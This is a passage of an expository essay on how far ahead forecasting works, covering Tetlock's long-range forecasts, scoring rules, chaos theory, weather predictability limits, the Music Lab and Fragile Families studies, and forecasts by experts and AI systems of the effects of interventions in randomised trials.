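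Sceptics can also object that Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, in a fairly calm period of history. He and his co-authors concede this. They wanted to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success because they were testing the claim that long-range political forecasting is impossible. Good forecasters can fail much sooner on subjects that change faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts about AI over just 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

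The nuclear experts' advantage remains if we count only the three countries that armed themselves, and also if we add the ones that worried governments most, such as Iran and Libya. This counts against the objection that the experts were lucky or merely better at dismissing easy cases like Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts had more knowledge to draw on for this subject, because the engineering needed for a bomb is better understood than the causes of secession. That fits the older record, in which forecasts based on physical constraints were also the most accurate, but two subjects are too few to test the explanation.

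Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists commit to numerical predictions before the next study, so that neither side can explain away every result. A strict sceptic might predict that experts will have no advantage beyond five years, and an optimist that they will lead by about 0.2 standard deviations. In this study, the experts led by 0.4 standard deviations on nuclear weapons. On borders, the other forecasters scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

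On both subjects, averaging everyone's probabilities gave a forecast that beat most of the individual forecasters, and it helped most at 25 years. A plain average even did slightly better there than a more elaborate method designed to pick out what each forecaster knew that the others didn't. Tetlock and colleagues think this is because disagreements about the distant future are mostly noise, which averaging removes.

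### Small risks over long periods

Forecasting an event over 25 years requires adding up the risk from every year, and people often do this badly. If an event has the same probability *f* in each period, and what happens in one period doesn't affect the next, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of avoiding it for a hundred years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 36.6%. The chance of at least one war in the century is therefore about 63.4%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high, and using the one-year risk for the whole century would give 1%, which is far too low.

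Tetlock's forecasters came closer to this formula than to simple addition, but they mostly raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should, by the formula, give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. But the formula assumes a constant risk, and real risks change. For example, a country that has gone ten years without building a bomb may have lost interest in building one.

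The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 40% for the next hundred, which matches a constant 5% per decade. The other forecasters gave 13% and 42%, though a constant 13% per decade would come to 75% over a century. Using averages somewhat exaggerates the gap between 42% and 75%, because the individual answers varied a lot. The groups disagreed sharply about the coming decade but gave nearly the same estimate for the century to 2097, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help us choose between their century estimates.

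By 2022 there had been no nuclear war, and the experts scored better than the others because they had given it a lower chance. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 across their 10- and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for the others. We see only one run of history, so we can't tell whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or the risk was almost nothing. This makes it very hard to use track records to decide whom to trust about rare disasters, because a forecaster who dismisses every possible disaster will have an excellent record until one happens.

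For such events Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a disaster strikes, someone who had given it a 1% chance scores 4.6 and someone who had given it 10% scores 2.3, so the first does twice as badly. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing a disaster that then happens, but if the disaster never happens, the score still can't show how likely it was.

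### Comparing forecasts of the same question

Forecasts can seem to improve as they reach further ahead if the long-range questions are easier. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning a very close by-election next month, and gives a 95% chance that the world will have more than nine billion people in 2050. She scores 0.25 on the by-election and, if she is right about the population, 0.0025 on that question, where lower is better.

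Even a single risk can become easier to forecast further ahead. If an event has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, it is hardest to forecast about 69 years out, when there is a 50% chance that it has happened. After 500 years, it will almost certainly have happened.

Open Philanthropy's predictions may have this problem. Its staff attach probabilities to their grants, for example a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 predictions that staff had marked true or false. The overall Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Accuracy was not clearly related to how far ahead staff were predicting, although only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead.

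Prieto suspects that staff avoid making long-range predictions about things that look hopelessly uncertain, and that the long-range predictions they do make are therefore easier. The data are also weaker because the person who made a prediction usually decided whether it had come true, and because about 600 other predictions had come due without anyone marking them true or false.

David Rhys Bernard, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, explains that differences in difficulty between questions can be handled by comparing early and late forecasts of the same question. Each question's average score is subtracted from the scores of its forecasts, so that forecasters no longer look good just because their question was easy. The adjusted scores then show whether forecasts made closer to the date the question was resolved did better.

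In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (2022), the blogger niplav compared forecasts both across questions and within the same question, using data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, two public websites where mostly hobbyists record predictions. The data contained about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus, each a running median of users' answers, and 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook. Across all questions, how far ahead a forecast was made had almost no relationship with its accuracy. The correlation between distance and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so longer-range forecasts on PredictionBook were very slightly better. Among forecasts of the same question, later ones were generally more accurate on both sites.

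We can't determine the forecasting horizon from these data. Estimates by niplav from the mixed data range from less than a day to 18 years, depending on the website and the type of curve. For forecasts of the same question, one method gives an average of more than 10²⁰ years, because accuracy on some questions barely changed with time and the fitted curve was almost flat. The analysis once contained large mistakes, and niplav warns that it might still contain some.

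Over three quarters of the forecasts on each site looked less than a year ahead. Dillon, who used the same two sites in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (2021), explains that longer forecasts are scarce because people in forecasting competitions want quick results and people in prediction markets, who bet on events, don't want to lock up their money for years. In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Dillon also reports that forecasters on both sites overestimated the chance of "yes", and that this bias seemed to grow the further ahead they looked. Someone who wants to improve a long-range forecast on these sites could start by moving it towards "no".

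Comparing forecasts of the same question has its own weaknesses. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 closes early if it happens, so the time left until the answer partly depends on the answer. The method also can't show how hard it would be to answer questions nobody has asked, including nearly all questions about the next century.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes its initial set of 1,000 questions for language models, members of the public and superforecasters. Some come from data series, such as share prices and interest rates. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about unusual events.

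In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, the first time any AI had done so. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and the newer systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under time pressure and without teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

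Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. In its summer 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

We can learn little about long-range forecasting from these results. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out that those resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, all 297 questions that Metaculus scored in its spring tournament were resolved between January and May 2026. AI systems may turn out to forecast further ahead than people, but we would still have to wait 25 years to score their 25-year forecasts.

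AI systems may help show whether forecasters fail because they know too little or because the world is unpredictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that if AI systems level off near the best humans, that would suggest people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If the systems keep improving, much of what looks like chance today is really due to ignorance.

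Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting accuracy has a limit close to the human level. In 2010 he and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes their games unusually hard to predict. On Metaculus, where many questions concern world politics, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the equivalent figure for sport. Alexander puts the chance that AI systems will forecast far better than the best humans at about 70%. His reply shows that football is a poor guide to how predictable politics is, but it doesn't show how much forecasts can still improve.

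### Forecasting the effect of a decision

Nearly all the forecasts scored over these time spans are state forecasts, which predict what will happen rather than what difference an action will make. Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and Tetlock asked whether Pakistan would test a bomb. Even Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants mostly describe what will happen after the grant. A prediction that a charity will open its new offices on time is correct if the offices open on time, whether or not the charity would have opened them without the money.

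Conditional forecasts come closer to what a donor needs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash, and lists such questions among those on which AI systems have yet to prove themselves. But even if a forecaster correctly estimates the probability of a crash with and without a Democratic victory, the difference might not measure the victory's effect. A crash could be more likely if the Democrats win simply because a weak economy turns voters against the party in power and also frightens investors. The forecaster would have to separate the effect of the victory from the effects of everything that tends to come with it.

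In 1997 a forecaster who expected nuclear tests in South Asia and North Korea also wrote that international sanctions would be too weak to overcome nationalism there. The tests took place, but world politics has no comparison group like that of a randomised trial. Nobody knows whether the tests would have come sooner without sanctions, so the claim about sanctions can't be scored.

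## Chaos and chance in social systems

Forecasting scores show that people become less accurate as they look further ahead, but the scores can't show whether more knowledge would fix this. Tetlock thought it wouldn't. He and Gardner wrote in 2015, as Tarsney notes, that nobody can forecast politics or the economy ten years ahead beyond the obvious, and they blamed the "butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems". Tarsney adds that if societies have such dynamics, we may be unable to predict our influence on the far future. The idea of butterfly dynamics comes from meteorology, where it has a precise meaning and is much easier to test.

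### How small errors grow

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied equations in which the present state of a system fixes its state at every later time. His main example was three equations for a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. When he solved them on a computer, the motion almost never settled into a repeating pattern. It was also unstable, so two runs that began with nearly the same values could end up far apart.

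Lorenz proved that if a system stays within limits and never repeats itself, small differences in its state must grow. The fluid's speed and temperature stay within limits, so sooner or later it comes back very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would from then on more or less repeat what it did last time. Since nobody can measure the present without some error, Lorenz concluded that forecasting the exact state of such a system far ahead may well be impossible. Scientists now call systems with this sensitivity to initial conditions chaotic, though Lorenz did not use the word "chaos" in 1963, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*.

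A much simpler rule has the same property. It multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the digit before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.31415926, it gives 0.1415926, then 0.415926. The rule is deterministic, but each step moves every digit one place to the left, so someone who knows only the first eight decimal places can forecast the leading digit for seven steps and then has to guess. To forecast one step further, she has to measure the starting number ten times more precisely.

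In many chaotic systems, small errors grow in roughly this way, by the same factor in each period:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(t) is the error after time *t*, *e* is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the rate of growth, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error we can tolerate. Putting Δ in place of δ(t) and solving for the time gives the horizon *T*:

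T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If we set Δ to the error that a simple baseline makes, *T* is the predictability horizon.

Suppose errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day) and the starting error is a thousandth of the largest error we can tolerate. An error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings, so the horizon is about 20 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only 6.6 days. Extending the horizon to 40 days would require measuring it a thousand times more precisely, and a one-year forecast would need a starting error about 10⁻⁵⁵ times the tolerable one.

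The forecast horizon depends much more on the growth rate λ than on the quality of the measurements. If errors doubled every two years instead of every two days, the same measurements would give a horizon of 20 years. So even if we knew politics was chaotic, we couldn't say how far ahead it could be forecast without also knowing λ.

Under this formula, better measurement always extends the prediction horizon, but in the atmosphere each improvement may extend it by less than the one before. Small gusts change within minutes and storms over days, and errors in the small, fast motions grow quickly and then spread to the larger ones. The smaller the starting error, the faster it grows at first. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added seven days to the horizon and each further one added half as much as the one before, all the improvements together could never add more than 14 days.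 Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe this kind of growth as the real butterfly effect and say that it sets the upper limit on how far ahead we can predict the weather.

### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

People often say that detailed weather forecasts can't reach beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report. The estimate was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. In simulations with more realistic physics, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

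Vonich and Hakim then looked for starting conditions that would give much longer forecasts. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and 732 starting times from 2020. They knew what weather had followed each one, so they adjusted the starting conditions until the model reproduced it as closely as possible. The error in the ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

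Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the weather of the following weeks. But the adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so Vonich and Hakim argued that a slightly different estimate of the starting weather would have been enough to forecast a month ahead.

The adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws instead of correcting mistakes about the weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by 21%, its largest improvement at any forecast range, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

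In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%. If changing the model works about as well as changing the starting conditions, a good fit doesn't show which of them was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting, which means matching the accidents of one particular stretch of weather.

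Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, which is another reason for caution. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by different amounts of time. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny errors in it grew slowly. The version with one-hour steps was useful for only two days, and tiny errors grew much faster, closer to the rate in models built from the laws of physics. Their explanation is that weather data recorded at long intervals leave out small, fast motions, so a model trained on such data learns how these motions affect large-scale weather on average but doesn't pick up the errors they would spread.

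GraphCast's forecasts may therefore last so long because the model lacks the process that meteorologists think limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim replied to this kind of objection by arguing that their forecasts had tracked the real atmosphere, which would be hard to do for a month if small-scale errors ruined forecasts within two weeks. Their follow-up has weakened that argument. For now, the limit on detailed forecasts looks closer to three weeks than to two in some places, and nobody knows whether a month is possible.

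### Two kinds of predictability

Lorenz later distinguished two kinds of predictability. The first is predicting how a system will develop from its starting state, as forecasters do when they use today's weather to predict Friday's. The second is predicting how a system's statistics will shift when outside conditions change. In January we can't predict whether it will rain in Chicago on 15 July, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January without measuring today's weather, because the northern half of the Earth will be tilted towards the Sun by then.

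Lorenz hinted at this distinction in his 1963 paper. He observed that the details of turbulent flow are very irregular while its statistics often behave regularly, and that weather forecasters need the details. Climate scientists can look decades ahead because they need only the statistics.

Weather forecasters can also predict further ahead by giving up some detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built an AI model designed to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather, two weeks to two months ahead. It was about as accurate as the leading European physics-based system, and more accurate on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

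Accurate short-range prediction doesn't guarantee accurate long-range prediction. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine leading AI weather models forward for a year. These models are excellent at forecasts of up to 15 days, but over a year some became wildly unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some lost the seasons, so they failed to predict even that winter would be cold.

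The same distinction applies to societies. Predicting who will be mayor of a particular town in 2060 would mean tracking the town from its present state. Estimating how a new voting rule would change turnout across a thousand towns is a prediction about statistics, and might be possible even if predicting the mayor is hopeless.

### Hit songs and viral tweets

Chaos is only one possible reason societies are hard to forecast. Another is noise, meaning that chance events keep interfering, so that two societies with exactly the same start would drift apart anyway. Forecasters may also lack data that would have let them predict the outcome. Or there may be path dependence, where people follow those who went before and an early accident decides the outcome. The cause determines what would improve forecasts. Collecting more data solves the problem of missing data, but it helps only slightly against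 chaos and does nothing about noise that hasn't happened yet.

We normally see only one run of history, which makes these causes hard to separate. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by creating several histories at once. They built a website, the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

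A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that couldn't see the download counts, so taste alone did not decide which songs succeeded. Success was also more unequal where people could see the counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, where the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

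The Music Lab experiment shows path dependence that began with chance differences. The worlds differed in who happened to arrive first and what those people liked, and later visitors amplified these differences. The experiment does not show small differences growing at a steady rate under a fixed rule, as they would in a chaotic system. Because the people and songs were interchangeable between worlds, studying them beforehand could not have removed the uncertainty.

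Waiting improves prediction much more under path dependence than under chaos. A weather forecaster who waits a week can forecast dates a week later, but still only the same number of days ahead. With films, songs and tweets, early success tends to bring more success, so someone who waits can pick whatever is already popular. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, give the example of a film's opening weekend, which is a good guide to its total takings but comes too late to help a producer decide which film to make.

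Interference can also shift people's choices in a clear direction. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), another experiment with an artificial music market, gave participants distorted information about which songs were popular. A song's popularity then depended less on how appealing it was, and people downloaded fewer songs in total.

Martin and colleagues tried to predict, before any retweeting began, how many times other users would retweet a given tweet. They used 852 million tweets containing links, posted by about 51 million users in February 2015. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and predicting every outcome exactly scores 1.

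Their best model reached an R² of 0.48. Nearly all of its predictive power came from how often people had retweeted the same user in the past. The content a tweet linked to was almost useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05. An earlier model that they describe predicted the average sizes for groups of tweets almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, but its R² for individual tweets was only 0.34.

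To find out how much better anyone could do, they simulated eight billion cascades, or chains of retweets, on an artificial network. Each user who received a post passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. If all posts were equally catchy, a forecaster who knew exactly how catchy they were and which user had posted each one could reach 0.93. If catchiness varied by 15% from post to post, a forecaster who knew this about each post could reach only 0.60, probably because the catchiest posts produce large cascades that vary a lot in size.

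These limits come from noise that Martin and colleagues added to the simulation. The simulation therefore shows how much a given amount of chance limits forecasts, but not how much chance there is in real life. The 0.48 from real tweets reflects some mixture of chance and missing data. The researchers suspect that chance explains much of the gap, because adding more data barely helped once they knew a user's record.

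### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions of outcomes closer to what donors care about than download counts are. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge, in which researchers were invited to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The researchers had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw the outcomes at 15 for half the families, and had to predict them for the rest.

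Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so one bad method can't explain the failure.

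Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, wanted to know what the teams had missed. They divided the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among children who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such children. It arises because the variables can combine in so many ways, and the teams had the grades of only 2,121 children to train on.

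The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families, most of them chosen because the best algorithm had been badly wrong about the child's grades. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died suddenly, after the last survey that the teams could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The algorithm had predicted that a boy called Charles would average 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4. He averaged 1.75 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement and playing video games. In other cases the important fact already existed, but the surveys hadn't asked about it. One girl, for example, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble.

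The interviews point to missing data, too few cases to learn from, and later shocks, none of which is evidence of chaos. The error is "irreducible" only with these particular variables. A question about helpful neighbours or a survey at the age of 14 might have reduced it. But Lundberg and colleagues doubt that there was a short list of such questions, because different facts mattered in almost every family. Collecting enough of these facts would also make the learning problem worse, since each new variable adds to the combinations that an algorithm has to learn about.

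### Games that never settle

The clearest evidence of true chaos in social behaviour comes from mathematical models. Economists usually assume that people playing a game will reach an equilibrium, where no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked whether players who learn from experience would ever reach one. They generated two-player games with random payoffs, kept the payoffs fixed, and had simulated players learn by a standard method.

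In some games the players settled on fixed strategies. In others their strategies cycled, or became chaotic and never repeated. Learning can fail to settle because each player keeps adapting to the other. If you notice that your opponent often plays rock, you start playing paper, but then she learns to play scissors and paper becomes a mistake. In complicated games with many moves, the chaos could involve so many dimensions that the strategies looked random, although a fixed rule produced them.

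Chaos may be more common in games with more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of conditions under which learning settles down in complicated games shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) also reports chaos in games with only two players and two moves each, and points out that a system can be chaotic even with some noise.

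These results show that simple learning rules are enough to produce chaos, so a society could be chaotic without anything unusual about its people. But the players were simulated, and real people may learn in cleverer ways. Real payoffs also aren't random. The 2017 paper presents its results as predictions to test in experiments with human players. Showing chaos in an actual economy or government would require measuring how fast small differences grow, and to do that, researchers would have to watch the same society more than once from nearly the same starting point.

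### Assassins who hit and assassins who miss

Luck sometimes decides a large event. In November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. Whether an attack on a leader succeeds often depends on such accidents, so countries where an attempt succeeded should otherwise resemble countries where one failed. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) used this similarity to compare the consequences of successful and failed attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004.

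When assassins killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than when they tried and failed, and on average the shift lasted. Successful attempts also affected how intense small conflicts became.

This is strong evidence that a tiny accident can change a country's institutions. It isn't evidence of chaos in the strict sense, because Jones and Olken didn't measure differences growing over time. They measured the effect of a ruler's death, a large and sudden change that happened to have a small cause, and even a very stable system could respond to such a change in the same way.

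Jones and Olken also estimated the effect of killing a ruler, though nobody could have predicted the consequences in any single case. A gunman in 1900 could not have known what would happen to his country if he killed its ruler. The direction of the effect was clear across many countries, but a difference of 13 percentage points means that in most of them the death either made no difference to whether a move towards democracy came the next year or made one that we can't identify.

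### The actual effect and the average effect

People who argue from chaos to despair often skip a step here. Suppose small acts really do change the distant future beyond recognition, for instance by changing which people meet and have children. The actual effect of such an act is then enormous and impossible to foresee. But a donor deciding what to do needs the average effect, taken over all the histories that her evidence leaves open:

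average effect at time *t* = E[V(t) with the act] − E[V(t) without it]

V(t) is how good the world is at time *t*, and E[…] means the average over possible histories, each weighted by its probability. The formula compares two averages, so even an act that completely changes individual histories has an average effect of zero if good and bad outcomes are as likely with it as without it.

The rule that shifts digits to the left shows how this can happen. Suppose someone will pay you the leading digit in pounds after 30 steps. You know only the first eight digits of the starting number, and each later digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A friend then adds a tiny amount to the starting number, with digits that begin in the ninth place and run on forever. Your payment will probably change, perhaps from £2 to £9 or from £8 to £1, but your expected payment is £4.50 both before and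 after the addition.

Suppose instead that your friend persuades the payer to give you £9 whenever the digit is 0. You still can't predict the payment, but its average rises from £4.50 to £5.40. Adding the tiny amount could also change the payment, but it leaves the average at £4.50.

The average effect on the distant future is zero only if three conditions hold. The act must not keep pushing on the system after it ends. The chances of each later state must be the same wherever the system began. And we must have no information that links the act to good outcomes rather than bad ones. If you knew the digit in the 31st place, you could work out whether your friend was helping you. Philosophers dispute whether our ignorance about real acts is ever as evenly balanced as our ignorance about such digits.

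The average can shift predictably when one of these conditions fails. A cigarette tax has an effect for as long as it is in force, so it can lower the number of smokers for decades even if no one can predict who will quit. Other acts have a lasting average effect because nothing pulls the system back to where it was. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral values get better or worse by one step in each period, with equal chances. If someone moves it up a step today, its expected position is one step higher at every later date. No historian could detect that extra step after 100 periods, because by then the society will typically have drifted about ten steps up or down. An act can also have a lasting average effect by changing the chance of something permanent, such as the extinction of a species.

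A small change can have a large or abrupt effect. Another simple rule replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*), over and over. When *r* is 3.82, the numbers jump about chaotically. When *r* is 3.83, they settle into a cycle of three values. Someone who had studied the rule only at 3.82 would have no reason to expect this, and a reformer who makes a small change to a society's rules could be in the same position.

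So a donor also needs a way to find out which way a push works. Jones and Olken could do this because assassins have attacked many leaders and luck determined which attacks succeeded, and the Music Lab researchers could because they ran eight worlds side by side. Nobody can rerun the next thousand years, so anyone hoping to improve them must rely on a theory of how the push works, or on trials that last a few years or decades.

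## Predicting what an intervention will do, tested in long trials

A randomised trial with a long follow-up is the closest researchers can get to seeing how people's lives would have gone with and without some kind of help. They use a lottery to divide people into a treatment group, which gets the help, and a control group, which doesn't, so at the start the groups differ only by chance. The difference between the groups' average outcomes years later is an estimate of the help's average effect. Families in trials also suffer shocks like the death of Bella's father, but in a large trial these mostly cancel out when the groups are compared.

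Trials measure different things, such as earnings, test scores and arrests. To compare effects across trials, researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies between people. If the standard deviation of men's heights is 7 centimetres, a diet that makes men 0.7 centimetres taller on average has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

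Using long trials also shortens the wait for an answer. Bernard proposed on Manifund using seven trials already under way whose only published results came from about two years after treatment began. Forecasters would see those results and predict the ones from five to ten years after treatment began. A prediction for year ten would then be about eight years beyond the latest results the forecaster had seen, but researchers could score it within months.

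### Can anyone predict long-run effects?

In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, including academics, experienced forecasters and members of the public. The participants predicted short-run and long-run effects in seven trials, all of which had measured an effect at least five years after treatment.

Academics and experienced forecasters did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Averaging many people's forecasts helped, as it had with Tetlock's forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons. The researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, advice on good forecasting, more detail about the intervention, or information about the place where it happened, but found no evidence that any of this improved accuracy.

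The experienced forecasters beat the academics on the main measure, which scored the whole range of effects a person considered likely. When Bernard scored only the central guess, he found no significant difference. The forecasters seem to have been better at judging how wrong they might be, though every group was overconfident. Few forecasters took part. Bernard had hoped to recruit 30, but he told Manifund he had spent only $1,100 of his $3,000 budget, enough to pay about 11 people for two hours at $50 an hour.

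The predictability horizon for these trials may therefore be less than ten years, much shorter than the nuclear experts' horizon in Tetlock's study. This evidence from impact forecasts supports the sceptic's first premise, that we can predict only so far ahead.

The forecasters may still have known something about the sign, because baselines can contain information too. Suppose a programme raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations after two years, and a simple rule predicts the same effect after ten. If the true effect at ten years is 0.1, the prediction is twice as high as it should be but has the right sign. A donor who follows the rule still funds a programme that works, even if experts do no better than the rule.

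### Why experts lose to "no effect"

Bernard and Schoenegger's study covers only seven trials. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and ask people to predict the results, provides a much larger sample, although it isn't limited to long-run effects. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. They had results for 66 of the projects.

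People overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was still a good guide to which effects would be large and which small. Academics did slightly better than others, though expertise in the field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, drew a more negative conclusion from five earlier studies in which 640 behavioural scientists had predicted the results of experiments. The scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often did worse. They too overestimated how well interventions work.

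These findings are compatible. Suppose three programmes have true effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, and an expert predicts 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30. Her ranking and the gaps between her forecasts are correct, but each forecast is too high by 0.20. Someone who predicts zero for all three is off by only 0.06 on average. Subtracting 0.20 from each of the expert's forecasts would make them perfect. A donor who knows that experts are too optimistic can therefore get useful advice from them, even if their forecasts are less accurate than predicting zero every time.

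Choosing between programmes mostly requires ranking them. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis asked 863 academic experts to predict the results of seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Given two policies, 65% of individual experts identified the one with the larger effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) found that 127 economists predicted the results of an education policy experiment far more accurately than a sample of 6,200 German households.

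AI forecasts of an intervention's effect are now clearly more accurate than always predicting zero. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models economists' preregistered study plans and asked them to predict the results. Each model was tested only on papers that came out after its training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting zero every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

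The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. The models' success suggests that much of what Bowen's scientists got wrong was knowable. But Vivalt chose recent studies with detailed plans, not trials with long follow-ups, and effects soon after a treatment may be much easier to predict than effects twenty years later.

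Vivalt's data provide another baseline. When she coded outcomes so that positive always meant better, few of the reported effects were negative. Someone who knew only that economists had chosen to study an intervention could guess that it helped and usually get the sign right. So predicting the sign shows skill only if the forecaster can also pick out the negative effects.

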